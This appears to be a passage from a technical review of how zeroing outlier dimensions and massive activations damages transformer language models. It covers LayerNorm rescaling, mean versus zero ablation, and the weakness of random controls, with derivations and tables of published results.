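| WiC | Whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (accuracy, %) | 67.5 → 68.4 | 69.0 → 69.9 |
| STS-B | Similarity of two sentences (correlation with human ratings × 100) | 58.6 → 63.1 | 56.6 → 60.6 |
| SST-2 | Positive or negative film review (accuracy, %) | 85.9 → 85.4 | 88.4 → 88.7 |
| IMDB | Positive or negative film review (accuracy, %) | 86.8 → 86.4 | 91.5 → 91.6 |
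| SST-5 | Film reviews in five grades (accuracy, %) | 46.2 → 46.1 | 46.9 → 47.0 |

The first two tests use cosine similarity. For WiC, Luo and colleagues compared the word's vectors in the two sentences and answered "same meaning" if their similarity exceeded a threshold. For STS-B, they averaged all the token vectors in each sentence and compared the averages. Cosine similarity has no learned weights, so it can't discount a dimension that is large in every vector. Removing that dimension lets differences in the other 767 count for more.

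The gain on WiC is small, about 49 more correct answers out of 5,428, and some of it may come from the choice of thresholds. Luo and colleagues tried nine thresholds, from 0.1 to 0.9, at every layer and reported the best result. Before clipping, random pairs of RoBERTa's vectors had an average similarity above 0.5, so the useful thresholds were near the top of the scale. Without clipping, four of the six models, including RoBERTa-base, did best at 0.9, the highest threshold tried. After clipping, all six did best at 0.5 or 0.6. More closely spaced thresholds near the top might have given the unclipped vectors a higher score.

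The improvement in sentence similarity is more convincing. Clipping raised the correlations of both base models on all seven collections of sentence pairs, by 0.1 to 5.9 points. However, the paper's appendix shows that a distilled BERT, a smaller model trained to imitate the original, got worse on five of the seven, even though the conclusion calls the results "uniformly better".

For the three film-review tests, Luo and colleagues kept the language model fixed and trained a linear classifier on the averaged vectors, once with the outliers and once with them clipped. Clipping never changed the accuracy by more than half a point, so the remaining dimensions contain enough information for the task. But the second classifier was trained without the outliers, so none of its weights depended on them. The result therefore doesn't show how accurate a classifier trained on intact vectors would be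 if the outliers were then removed.

Kovaleva and colleagues also tested on SST-2, where zeroing BERT's two outliers after fine-tuning lowered the score by 20.8 points instead of half a point. The two experiments differ in several ways, including which dimensions were zeroed, how many layers were affected, and whether the zeroing came before or after training.

Another experiment by Kovaleva and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of ablating before rather than after fine-tuning. They zeroed dimensions 308 and 381 in every layer before fine-tuning, so that the rest of the model could adapt, and the SST-2 score fell by only 1.7 points. The STS-B score fell by 1.6 points, compared with 44.1 when they zeroed the same dimensions after fine-tuning.

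## How does zeroing one dimension change all the others?

Zeroing one coordinate inside a model changes all the others because the next normalization step divides every coordinate by a number calculated from all of them. Zeroing a very large value shrinks that number, so all the other values grow. Clipping the outliers from a finished vector, by contrast, leaves its other coordinates unchanged.

### How much the other values grow

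Suppose that a hidden state has $d$ coordinates. One of them equals $a$, and the others have mean 0 and standard deviation $s$. The mean over all $d$ coordinates is then $\mu = a/d$. Leaving out the tiny constant $\epsilon$, the variance is

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{(d-1)s^2 + a^2}{d} - \frac{a^2}{d^2} = \frac{d-1}{d}\left(s^2 + \frac{a^2}{d}\right).$$

With the large coordinate set to zero, the variance is $\sigma_0^2 = \frac{d-1}{d}s^2$. The ratio of the two divisors is therefore

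$$\frac{\sigma}{\sigma_0} = \sqrt{1 + \frac{a^2}{d\,s^2}}.$$

LayerNorm divides by $\sigma$ before the ablation and by $\sigma_0$ after it, so zeroing the coordinate multiplies all the others by $\sigma/\sigma_0$. The mean also moves from $a/d$ to 0, which shifts the others by the same small amount before the division. RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean, so it causes no shift, and its factor of $\sqrt{1 + a^2/((d-1)s^2)}$ is practically the same as LayerNorm's.

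Here are some values for a vector as wide as BERT-base's, with $d = 768$ and $s = 1$:

| Value of $a$ | Growth factor for the other coordinates | Shift before division | Number of ordinary coordinates it equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0007 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.06 | 0.013 | 88 |
| 20 | 1.23 | 0.026 | 263 |
| 50 | 2.06 | 0.065 | 587 |

The last column follows from LayerNorm's division, which makes the squares of the 768 values add up to 768 before the gains and biases are applied. If one coordinate is 20 before the division and the others are about 1, that coordinate takes up 34% of the total. Zeroing it leaves the whole total to the other 767 coordinates, so they get larger.

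The shift in the mean matters much less than the change in scale. At $a = 50$, normalization turns two ordinary coordinates of 1 and -1 into 0.45 and -0.52. With the large coordinate zeroed, it turns them into 1.00 and -1.00.

The usual control, zeroing a random dimension, doesn't account for this rescaling, because zeroing one ordinary dimension makes the others grow by less than 0.1%. To make them grow by a factor of 1.23, researchers would have to zero about 263 random dimensions, a third of the vector, which would also remove a lot of information. The usual control can therefore show that the choice of dimension matters, but not whether the harm comes from losing the outlier's own value or from the growth of the other 767.

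Zeroing a smaller outlier barely changes the other coordinates. For example, Dettmers and colleagues used a threshold of 6. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, if the other coordinates have a standard deviation of about 1.2, which fits their usual range of -3.5 to 3.5, zeroing a value of 6 makes them grow by only 0.3%. The growth becomes substantial when $a$ approaches $s\sqrt{d}$, which is about 77 in this example.

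When a vector has several large coordinates, each can also hide the effect of zeroing another. With two coordinates of 50 in a 768-dimensional vector, zeroing one makes the rest grow by a factor of only 1.33, because the other keeps the divisor large. Zeroing both makes the rest grow by a factor of 2.74, far more than 1.33 squared. This could help explain why zeroing BERT-base's two outliers together did more damage than the sum of the damage from zeroing each alone.

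This rescaling could also help explain why zeroing one dimension in GPT-2 large hardly mattered, while zeroing six together raised perplexity more than 300-fold. If six of its 1,280 coordinates had values of 50, zeroing one would make the others grow by 9%, and zeroing all six would make them grow by a factor of about 3.6. But Kovaleva and colleagues don't report how large the six dimensions were, so this is only a possibility.

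### Three changes in one edit

The growth comes on top of the loss of the coordinate itself. That coordinate can be split into its average over many texts, $m$, and its variation around the average, $v$. Consider one output of a linear layer that reads an RMSNorm-normalized vector, with the gains included in the weights $w$. Let $R$ be the weighted sum of all the other coordinates. The output is

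$$u = \frac{w_j(m+v) + R}{\sigma}$$

in the intact model and $u_0 = R/\sigma_0$ after the ablation. The difference is

$$u_0 - u = -\frac{w_j v}{\sigma} - \frac{w_j m}{\sigma} + \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma_0} - 1\right)\frac{R}{\sigma}.$$

The first term is the loss of the coordinate's variation, the only part of it that can carry information about the text. The second is the loss of a nearly constant value, which varies slightly because $\sigma$ differs from token to token. A linear layer multiplies this value by its weights and adds the result to its outputs for every token, so the value works as an extra bias. The later layers learned their weights with that bias present. The third term is the growth of all the other coordinates.

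The terms' relative sizes depend on the model. Qiu and colleagues trained a 24.6-billion-parameter model in which dimension 304 is an outlier. The RMSNorm gain for that dimension falls as low as 0.004, while most gains are close to 1. With 2,048 dimensions, RMSNorm can't produce a value above $\sqrt{2048} \approx 45$ before the gain, so a gain of 0.004 reduces the outlier to at most 0.18. At that point in the model, zeroing the dimension would directly remove almost nothing, and nearly all of the immediate change would come from the third term.

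Qiu and colleagues also prove that if the outlier accounts for a fraction $r$ of the vector's length and its gain is close to zero, the root mean square of the normalized output is at most about $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times the largest gain. For RMSNorm, $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ is exactly the reciprocal of the growth factor above. They argue separately that the purpose of outliers is to produce this rescaling.

### Through a BERT layer

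In BERT, the three changes happen at different places. Suppose that researchers zero the gain and bias of dimension 308 in every output LayerNorm:

1. The output LayerNorm of one layer calculates its mean and variance before it applies any gains or biases. The edit therefore removes coordinate 308 and leaves the other 767 unchanged at this point.
2. The attention sublayer of the next layer reads this vector without normalizing it first. Its queries, keys and values lose both the constant and the varying part of the coordinate.
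3. The layer adds the attention output to the vector, and the attention LayerNorm normalizes the sum. The large value is missing, so the divisor is smaller and the other coordinates grow.
4. The attention LayerNorm then applies its own gain and bias to coordinate 308. The edit didn't change these, so the bias writes a constant back into the coordinate. Most of the lost variation stays lost.
5. The feed-forward network reads this partly restored vector and adds its output, which can also contribute to coordinate 308. The output LayerNorm normalizes the sum, with another change of scale if the coordinate is still smaller than usual, and the edit sets the coordinate to zero again.

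The appendix of *BERT Busters* reports that the feed-forward network's output weights for dimensions 308 and 381 are unusually large, as is its output bias for 308. The model can therefore rebuild a zeroed dimension's value in several ways within a layer, and the edit removes that value each time.

The growth factors don't multiply from layer to layer, because each LayerNorm renormalizes the vector it receives. But the next LayerNorm doesn't fully cancel a uniform change of scale, because the feed-forward network is nonlinear and has biases that don't grow with its input. A larger input therefore changes the direction of the network's output as well as its size.

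Zeroing both outliers in layers 11 and 12 raised BERT-base's loss much more than zeroing them in layer 12 alone. Rescaling could help explain this, because zeroing them in layer 11 means layer 12 normalizes a vector without its large values. The missing coordinates themselves could also contribute, because layer 12 uses that vector as input.

The published gains and biases allow a rough estimate of how much the other coordinates in BERT-base grow when an outlier is zeroed. Suppose an outlier coordinate's normalized value is 10, or ten standard deviations from that token's mean, before the output LayerNorm applies its gain and bias. For dimension 308 in layer 11, the gain of 1.671 and the bias of -0.667 turn this into about 16 (or -17 if the normalized value is -10). Zeroing it would make the other coordinates grow by 25 to 30%, ignoring what attention adds before the next LayerNorm.

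Dimension 381 in the same layer has a gain of only 0.185, and the same normalized value of 10 becomes about 3. Zeroing this dimension would make the others grow by about 1%. In layers 4 to 6, where Puccetti and colleagues found that removing dimension 381 does the most harm, its gain is between 0.36 and 0.41, and the others would grow by roughly 2%. A much more extreme normalized value would change these estimates, but 10 is already very large, and the maximum in 768 dimensions is 27.7.

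Rescaling is therefore a plausible cause of the damage from zeroing dimension 308, but a weak one for 381. Most of the damage from zeroing 381 probably comes from losing its own value, whether that value is constant or varying. Someone with the model could quickly determine how much the other dimensions grow by measuring the divisors with and without each dimension.

### Through a GPT-2 layer

When researchers zero an outlier coordinate directly in GPT-2's hidden state, the other coordinates there keep their values. But the LayerNorm before each attention and feed-forward sublayer makes a normalized copy with a smaller divisor, so the sublayer receives larger values in all the other coordinates. Each sublayer then adds its altered output to a hidden state that hasn't grown, which also changes the balance between old and new content. GPT-2 has no LayerNorm between layers with a bias that could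 restore the zeroed coordinate, but later sublayers can add to it again unless researchers zero it at every layer.

Attention scores grow by the square of the growth factor, because each score is the product of a query and a key, and both grow by that factor. This estimate ignores the biases and the outlier's own lost contribution. If two tokens' scores differ by 2, they get attention weights of 88% and 12%. Zeroing a coordinate of 20 in a 768-dimensional vector would widen the gap to about 3 and change the weights to 95% and 5%. Zeroing a coordinate of 50 would widen it to 8.5, and the first token would get more than 99.9%.

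Growth alone should therefore make attention more concentrated, but Dettmers and colleagues found that zeroing their outliers made it flatter, so rescaling doesn't explain the result. If they zeroed the values after the normalization, the other dimensions didn't grow at that point, and attention flattened because the outliers' own contribution was lost. If they zeroed them before the normalization, that loss must have outweighed the growth.

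The final LayerNorm applies the growth factor to the logits, which makes the model more confident whether or not it is right. For example, multiplying three tokens' logits of 2, 1 and 0 by 2.06 changes their probabilities from 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0% to about 87%, 11% and 1%. The ranking stays the same, so accuracy wouldn't change, but if the third token is correct, the loss rises from 2.4 to 4.3.

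Whether an experiment includes any of this depends on where the researchers make the cut:

| Experiment | Where the edit falls | Do the other coordinates grow? |
|---|---|---|
| Kovaleva and colleagues, BERT | Output LayerNorm of every layer | Yes, from the next attention LayerNorm onward |
| Kovaleva and colleagues, GPT-2 large | Feed-forward weights and biases that write to the coordinate | Yes, to the extent that the coordinate shrinks |
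| Dettmers and colleagues | Just before the query, key and value matrices | Probably not in the copy that attention reads |
| Roh and colleagues | Hidden state at every layer | Yes, at every later normalization |
| Timkey and van Schijndel, GPT-2's last layer | Final LayerNorm | No |
| Macocco and colleagues | After the final normalization | No |

The two experiments in which the other dimensions did not grow found less damage than the worst cases elsewhere. This is consistent with rescaling being harmful, but both experiments zeroed dimensions after the last layer, which limits the damage regardless of rescaling.

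### Rescaling in practice

Cheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured the growth directly, though in models that generate video, in *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations*. These models turn random noise into video step by step, and each has one dominant dimension with very large values at most tokens. The researchers zeroed that dimension in Wan2.1, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, at the tokens of the first frame and at the beginning and end of each later frame. They then measured how much the next layer's sublayers added to the hidden state.

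Zeroing the dimension increased the attention and feed-forward outputs at the edited tokens to between 1.3 and 1.5 times their normal size. Setting it to 2.5 times its largest normal value cut both outputs roughly in half. At unedited tokens in the interior of the frames, zeroing increased attention outputs by only 7% and hardly changed feed-forward outputs. The derivation predicts this, since each token has its own divisor and the edit affects other tokens only through attention. Zeroing the dimension also tended to make the videos worse, but the measurements don't show how much of that came from the larger outputs.

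How much the other dimensions grow isn't enough to predict the damage, at least when the growth affects only one or two tokens. In *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025) zeroed massive activations in the output of the feed-forward networks where they arise. These values are at least 1,000 times the median magnitude, so removing one should make the token's other coordinates grow more than tenfold at the next normalization, provided the value doesn't reappear. GPT-2's perplexity on WikiText rose only from 14.8 to 14.9, but the same edit raised LLaMA2-13B's from 4.4 to about 1.3 million.

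*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* provides some evidence that a wrong scale at every token can severely damage a model that hasn't been trained to adapt to it. The researchers replaced each LayerNorm's divisor in GPT-2, which normally varies by token, with a constant equal to its average. Doing this to all the LayerNorms at once ruined the model beyond repair, even though it removed no coordinate. When they replaced one LayerNorm at a time and trained the model briefly after each change, the final loss on filtered text was within 0.1 of the best comparison model's.

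### Holding the scale fixed

The direct way to separate the effect of rescaling from the effect of losing the coordinate is to record each token's LayerNorm divisor in the intact model and reuse it during the ablation. Researchers often call this freezing LayerNorm, and have developed it mostly for attention heads and individual feed-forward neurons.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, wanted to know why a model often loses less than expected when they remove an attention head. If $S$ and $S'$ are the final LayerNorm's divisors before and after the ablation, and no later component responds to the change, the correct token's logit changes by

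$$\Delta\mathrm{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\mathrm{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE},$$

where $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ is the change in the head's own contribution to that logit. Suppose that the logit is 15 and the head contributed 0.3 of it. Removing the head lowers the logit by about 0.3, but if the remaining values also grow by 2%, the logit rises by 0.3 again. The head then appears to be useless.

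Rushing and Nanda tested one head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where it contributed most to the correct answer. LayerNorm's divisor shrank on all of those tokens when they zeroed the head's output, and on 91% of them when they replaced that output with the head's output on other text. Across several models, they estimate that LayerNorm makes up for around 30% of an ablated head's direct contribution, though they treat this as a rough indication. They recommend either freezing LayerNorm or avoiding zero ablation, which changes the length of the hidden state the most.

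Rescaling usually hides the damage from ablating an attention head, but it could easily add to the damage from zeroing an outlier dimension. A growth factor of 1.23 would raise a logit of 15 by about 3.5 and raise the wrong tokens' positive logits in the same proportion.

Stolfo and colleagues froze the final LayerNorm's divisor in GPT-2 Small while replacing one neuron's activation at a time with its average. They compared six "entropy neurons", which have large output weights but hardly affect the logits directly, with 100 random neurons. Freezing the divisor didn't significantly change the effect on the loss for the random neurons. For the entropy neurons, it removed much of that effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. The entropy neurons write almost entirely in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to almost zero, so they influence the predictions mainly by making the divisor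 larger.

An outlier dimension with a tiny gain would resemble an entropy neuron, since both mainly change the vector's length. Random controls are weak here because the random neurons show no rescaling effect, even in a model where some neurons work mainly through rescaling.

Freezing the final LayerNorm divisor can considerably change the measured effect of even ordinary attention heads. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* compares each head's effect on the correct logit in GPT-2 Small with the divisor frozen and with it free to change. The two measurements differ by 49% of the average effect.

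*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough of these tests, which froze every LayerNorm instead of only the last. It studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads normally supply the answer, "Mary", and eight backup heads compensate if researchers remove those three. Gong and colleagues tried to find the backups by looking for heads that become more important after the removal.

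The method ranked a true backup above another head 94% of the time. Freezing every divisor at its value before the ablation raised this to 98%. The backups kept about 80% of their increase in importance, while the average increase among the other heads disappeared. Some heads had therefore looked more important only because the ablation changed the scale of the vectors they read or wrote.

None of these tests zeroed an outlier dimension, and no published study appears to have frozen the scale while zeroing one. The experiment would be simple to run in BERT-base, where zeroing both outliers raises the loss from 2.30 to 4.53. If freezing every divisor reversed most of that increase, rescaling would be the main cause of the damage. The reverse experiment would keep both dimensions but use the divisors from the ablated run, to measure how much harm the wrong scale does by itself.

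With its divisors frozen, LayerNorm could no longer correct a vector that had become too long or too short for some other reason. If the ablation disturbed attention in an early layer, for instance, the error could grow through the later layers in a way that it couldn't in the normal model. A large recovery in loss during the frozen run would therefore be stronger evidence for rescaling than a loss that stayed high would be against it.

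## Does the damage come from lost information or from the value zero?

Zeroing an outlier dimension removes any information about the text that it carries to later layers. It also gives those layers a value they may never have received in training, which could do harm even if the dimension carried no information. Researchers can partly separate the two effects by substituting a nonzero value.

### Four replacement values

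Suppose an attention head adds about 100 to the hidden state whatever the text. The head provides no information about the text, but zeroing it could still ruin the model because later layers learned their weights with the 100 in place. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (Bhargav and Gu, 2024) uses this example and credits the argument to the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda.

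If the output varies a little, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 1, only that variation can carry information. For an output with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the average squared change is $s^2 + (m-c)^2$ when it is replaced with a constant $c$, and $2s^2$ when it is replaced with its value on an unrelated text.

| Ablation | Value put in | What the model loses | Average squared change |
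|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | The variation and the constant | 10,001 |
| Mean | 100 | The variation | 1 |
| Resample | The value on another text, such as 99 or 101 | The correct variation (it gets another text's instead) | 2 |
| Optimal | Whichever constant gives the lowest loss | The variation | At least 1 |

If damage were proportional to the squared change, zeroing would do about 10,000 times as much damage as mean ablation, and almost none of the damage from zeroing would come from lost information.

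Mean ablation also leaves the length of the hidden state almost unchanged in this example, so it avoids most of the rescaling that zeroing causes. Comparing the two methods therefore can't show whether removing the constant does harm directly or through LayerNorm.

The choice of texts to average over also matters. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that mean and resample ablation delete only what varies across the reference dataset. If every text in the dataset has the same grammatical structure, ablation doesn't remove what the component contributes to processing that structure.

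Mean ablation can make a component look less useful than it is. Bhargav and Gu trained a three-layer transformer to continue sequences of vectors and mean-ablated the heads in its middle layer. The error rose only from 0.0001 to 0.0002. They reasonably conclude that the heads' outputs depend little on the input. They also conclude that the heads are comparatively less useful, but this doesn't follow, because a head may supply a constant that the model needs, and mean ablation would leave that constant in place.

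Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, divide the damage from an ablation into "deletion", the loss of information about the input, and "spoofing", in which the replacement value misleads later layers or puts them in a state they never met in training. To reduce spoofing, they replace the component's value with the constant

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}(M(x;a),\, M(x))\big],$$

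where $M(x)$ is the intact model's output on text $x$, $M(x;a)$ is its output with the component set to $a$, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart they are. No other replacement that ignores the text can do less damage on average. Such a replacement is either a constant or a random choice among constants, and a random choice can't beat the best constant. There is no formula for $a^*$, so Li and Janson start from the component's mean and improve the value by gradient descent.

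Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2 Small with sentences in which the model has to supply the right name. For the median attention head or feed-forward sublayer, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. By their definitions, about 89% of the damage from zeroing a typical component came from the value zero rather than from lost information. If damage were proportional to the squared change in a component's output, the mean would have been the best constant replacement. These components are much larger than a single dimension, and Li and Janson didn't test outlier dimensions separately.

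### When zero is the gentler choice

Setting activations to zero can also do less damage than setting them to their mean. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, trained convolutional networks to classify CIFAR-10 images and disabled more and more of their feature maps, the grids of values that the learned filters produce. Accuracy fell significantly less when they set the maps to zero than when they set them to their means.

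The likely reason is that these networks use ReLU, a function that turns every negative number into zero, so zero is a common value for their units. A unit might be 0 on 90% of images and 10 on the rest. Setting it to zero would change nothing on most images, while setting it to its average, 1, would give it a value it never takes. Morcos and colleagues warn that a network would probably perform much worse if a unit were fixed at any value that is very unlikely in its training data. For an outlier dimension, zero is more likely than the average to be such a value.

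Zeroing a component sometimes does about as much damage as replacing its output with its average (mean ablation). *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports ablating the five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that matter most for GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. Zeroing the heads lowered performance by 40.6%, and mean ablation lowered it by 36.3%, a difference smaller than the spread between test samples. Zeroing five random heads lowered it by about 6%. Most of the damage from ablating the five important heads must come from losing the variation in their outputs, because mean ablation keeps the average.

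### The mean of what?

A mean ablation tests very little if the mean is close to zero. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) searched seven language models for units that respond differently to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A unit here is one coordinate of the hidden state at one layer. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, they disabled the top 1% of units and measured how often the model still preferred the grammatical sentence.

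Mean ablation used a single mean for all units in all layers. In five of the models, this mean is within about 0.0001 of zero, so zero and mean ablation were practically the same edit. The resulting drops in accuracy correlate at 0.988 to 0.999 across the 67 phenomena in these models, but this is not strong evidence that the replacement value doesn't matter. The correlation is only 0.54 in GPT-2 XL, where the mean is often well away from zero, and 0.77 in Gemma-3-4B.

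The replacement value affected the control more than the main result. Disabling the selected units lowered accuracy by 7.6 points with zero and 7.9 with the mean. Disabling random units lowered it by 1.7 points with zero but 5.8 with the mean, so the gap between selected and random units fell from 5.9 points to 2.1. An unsuitable value can apparently make even random units look important. If the five models with near-zero means behaved the same way in both tests, the extra loss for random units must come from GPT-2 XL and Gemma, at about 14 points each on average.

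*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for weights. In a small Gemma model, replacing damaged weights with one global mean had almost the same effect on the next-token probabilities as zeroing them, with a median difference of about 2% in KL divergence. Using row or column means instead made the generated text more variable.

### Massive activations and their own average

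Two groups compared replacing massive activations with zero and with a mean, and got opposite results. Sun and colleagues edited LLaMA-2's hidden state once, in the layer where the massive activations first appear, setting those values either to zero or to their own averages over 100 text samples. Raman and colleagues edited the output of the feed-forward network where the massive activations arise, and their mean was the average of that output over all tokens and dimensions.

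The table gives perplexities on WikiText and includes results from Owen and colleagues, who followed Sun and colleagues' method with separate averages for the first token and for later ones.

| Study | Model | Intact | Set to zero | Set to a mean | Which mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | LLaMA2-13B | 4.88 | 5,729 | 4.88 | The activation's own |
| Raman and colleagues | LLaMA2-13B | 4.36 | 1,309,212 | 1,301,562 | The whole tensor's |
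| Owen and colleagues | LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 | The activation's own |
| Raman and colleagues | LLaMA-3.2-3B | 5.57 | 1,138,151 | 1,124,112 | The whole tensor's |
| Owen and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 | The activation's own |
| Raman and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 6.52 | 71,836 | 71,216 | The whole tensor's |

The results agree once the mean of each massive activation is distinguished from the mean of the whole tensor. In LLaMA2-13B, the larger of the two massive activations averages about -1,278 and the other about -788. Together they contribute only about -0.4 to the mean of that token's 5,120 coordinates, and averaging over the other tokens shrinks this contribution further. The tensor's mean is therefore almost as far from either activation's usual value as zero is.

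Raman and colleagues' exact figures may not be reliable. The number 1,301,562.25 appears twice in their table, for different models on different datasets, so at least one entry is probably a copying error. However, the other models in the table show the same pattern.

Accuracy shows the same pattern as perplexity. LLaMA2-13B averages 71.9% across five question-answering and reasoning tasks. Setting the massive activations to zero lowers this to 37.5%, slightly below chance, but setting each to its own mean leaves it at 71.9%. The larger massive activation has a standard deviation of only 14.6, so zero is about 87 standard deviations from its mean.

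Sun and colleagues conclude that massive activations work as constant biases. They have strong evidence that the exact size of the activations doesn't matter, but the edit left the activations at their usual tokens. In LLaMA2-7B, one of those tokens is the first full stop or line break, whose position depends on the text. The model could still be using the presence of a massive activation to mark such tokens.

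Setting an activation to a highly unusual value doesn't always do much harm, either. Owen and colleagues found that zeroing the massive activations raised perplexity only from 4.91 to 5.28 in Falcon-2-11B, from 6.08 to 6.23 in Phi-4 and from 5.49 to 5.52 in Gemma-3-12B. They found no clear way to predict which models would fail.

Raman and colleagues also report that zeroing the large values one step earlier, before the last matrix of the feed-forward network, is nearly harmless. Perplexity rose from 4.36 to 4.37 in LLaMA2-13B and from 5.57 to 6.24 in LLaMA-3.2-3B. This is surprising, because zeroing the values there should also remove the massive activations.

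It may not remove them completely. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, on one sample text, the two largest outputs fell from about 328 and -303 to 24 and -22. If the smaller pair is in the same two dimensions at the same token, the original pattern remains at about a fourteenth of its size. These two values could still dominate the normalized vector and give later layers nearly their usual input. Zeroing the outputs directly would destroy the pattern. The paper doesn't report where the smaller values are, so this is only a guess.

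### Outlier channels in LLaMA-3.2-3B

Raman and colleagues ran a separate experiment on outlier channels, their term for outlier dimensions, in which they replaced weights rather than values in the hidden state. They report that perplexity in LLaMA-3.2-3B rose from 7.83 to as much as 61.9, with the highest figure coming from changes to the gains in the model's normalization layers.

They selected channels whose weights were more than 6, 4 or 2 standard deviations from the mean, replaced those weights with a mean, and did the same to an equal number of random channels. Each cell below gives the perplexity for outliers, then for random channels. (The intact perplexity is 7.83 here but 5.57 in their massive-activation tests of the same model, also on WikiText. They don't explain the difference.)

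| Weights replaced | Beyond 6 standard deviations | Beyond 4 | Beyond 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization gains | 8.35 / 7.83 | 11.42 / 7.91 | 61.95 / 8.04 |
| Query, key and value matrices | 7.84 / 7.83 | 7.92 / 7.84 | 10.97 / 14.04 |
| Feed-forward matrices | 7.83 / 7.83 | 7.91 / 7.85 | 15.38 / 9.50 |

The most extreme gains have a fairly small effect on their own. Replacing those beyond 6 standard deviations adds about half a point to perplexity, and the large increase appears only when the threshold drops to 2. The paper doesn't give the number of channels at each threshold. If the gains followed a normal distribution, about 140 of the model's 3,072 dimensions would lie beyond 2 standard deviations, far more than the handful of outliers in the BERT experiments.

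The edit to the gains also doesn't remove a dimension. The appendix describes the replacement value as the "channel mean", which is unclear because each channel has only one gain. The researchers used the mean of the whole gain vector in a closely related test, and probably here too. If so, the edit made unusual gains average, and a dimension with a very small gain would reach the next sublayer with a larger value than before. The experiment shows that LLaMA-3.2-3B depends on having unequal gains, but not that it depends on the information in its outlier dimensions.

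The random control is weak because it makes a smaller change. Setting an outlier gain in the last column to the average moves it by at least 2 standard deviations by construction, while a random gain typically moves by less than 1. Even so, at the loosest threshold, replacing random channels in the query, key and value matrices did more damage than replacing outliers. Raman and colleagues suggest that those outliers may be less essential.

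Another of their tests has a fairer control. They identified the channels in the query matrix, about 1% of the total, that produce new outliers in its output even though their weights have ordinary means and standard deviations. Setting those weights to their means raised LLaMA2-13B's perplexity from 4.36 to 775, while doing the same to a random 1% of channels raised it only to 4.45. Because the selected and random channels had similar weights, the size of the edit is less likely to explain the difference. But these channels are coordinates of the attention queries, not of the hidden state.

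### What random dimensions fail to control for

Most studies of outlier dimensions compare ablating them with ablating an equal number of random dimensions. The two ablations differ in how large a change they make and in what they remove.

Sun and colleagues' measurements make this clear for massive activations. As a control, they zeroed an equal number of values close to the median magnitude and saw no loss of performance. In LLaMA2-7B, the value at such a position averages 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The largest massive activation averages 2,556.8 with a standard deviation of 141. The formula for the squared change gives:

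| Value set to zero | Typical change | Share of the squared change from lost variation |
|---|---|---|
| Median-sized | 0.36 | 69% |
| Largest massive activation | 2,561 | 0.3% |

Zeroing an ordinary value is close to mean ablation because its mean is near zero, whereas zeroing a massive activation mostly removes a constant. The control therefore can't show whether the massive activation is special or whether any change of 2,500 in the hidden state would be disastrous.

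The mismatch is smaller for outlier dimensions, but the same problem applies. It may also affect BERT-base's two outliers differently. An output LayerNorm produces exactly zero at dimension $j$ when the normalized input is

$$\hat{x}_j = -\frac{\beta_j}{\gamma_j}.$$

With the layer 11 parameters that Kovaleva and colleagues list, the output is zero when the normalized value is -6.7 for dimension 381 and 0.4 for dimension 308. Normalized values have a standard deviation of about 1 within each vector, so -6.7 would be extreme, and the output for dimension 381 is probably almost never zero in the intact model. A value of 0.4 would be ordinary for most dimensions, though perhaps not for 308, which tends to have large values.

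### Choosing dimensions by the damage they do

Puccetti and colleagues define outlier dimensions partly by the damage that removing them causes, so their finding that these dimensions are unusually harmful to remove is partly true by definition. Their experiments can still show how few such dimensions there are, how far the damage exceeds the threshold, and whether it also occurs on other tasks.

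This circularity affects the tests in which researchers picked the most damaging dimensions, which are Kovaleva and colleagues' tests on ELECTRA, XLNet and BART and Roh and colleagues' tests on Gemma and Qwen. Kovaleva and colleagues' main BERT results are unaffected.

Chance also inflates the worst dimension's measured effect when a study uses the same data to select that dimension and to measure its effect, as Roh and colleagues' sweep did. If the measured effects of removing each of 768 dimensions were only independent random noise, the largest would typically be a little over three standard deviations above the average. Kryvosheieva and colleagues avoided this problem by using 500 sentence pairs per phenomenon to select units and another 500 to measure accuracy.

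### A matched control

Research on circuits, the sets of components that a model uses for a particular task, offers a better starting point. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026), the control is a random set of components from outside the circuit, with the same number of each type. The circuit's "necessity" is the extra accuracy lost compared with that control, as a fraction of the intact accuracy:

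$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{control}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{circuit}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{intact}}}$$

The same formula applies to Kovaleva and colleagues' MNLI result. BERT-base scores 84.1 intact, 84.4 with two random dimensions zeroed and 56.2 with both outliers zeroed, so the outliers' necessity is $(84.4-56.2)/84.1$, or about 34%.

Li and Subramani repeated their tests with mean ablation, and their conclusions held. They also compared ablating a task's own circuit with ablating the circuits of other tasks. With one of their two methods for finding circuits of heads and feed-forward sublayers, ablating the task's own circuit did only 0.7 points more damage. A component can therefore have high necessity for a task without doing anything specific to that task.

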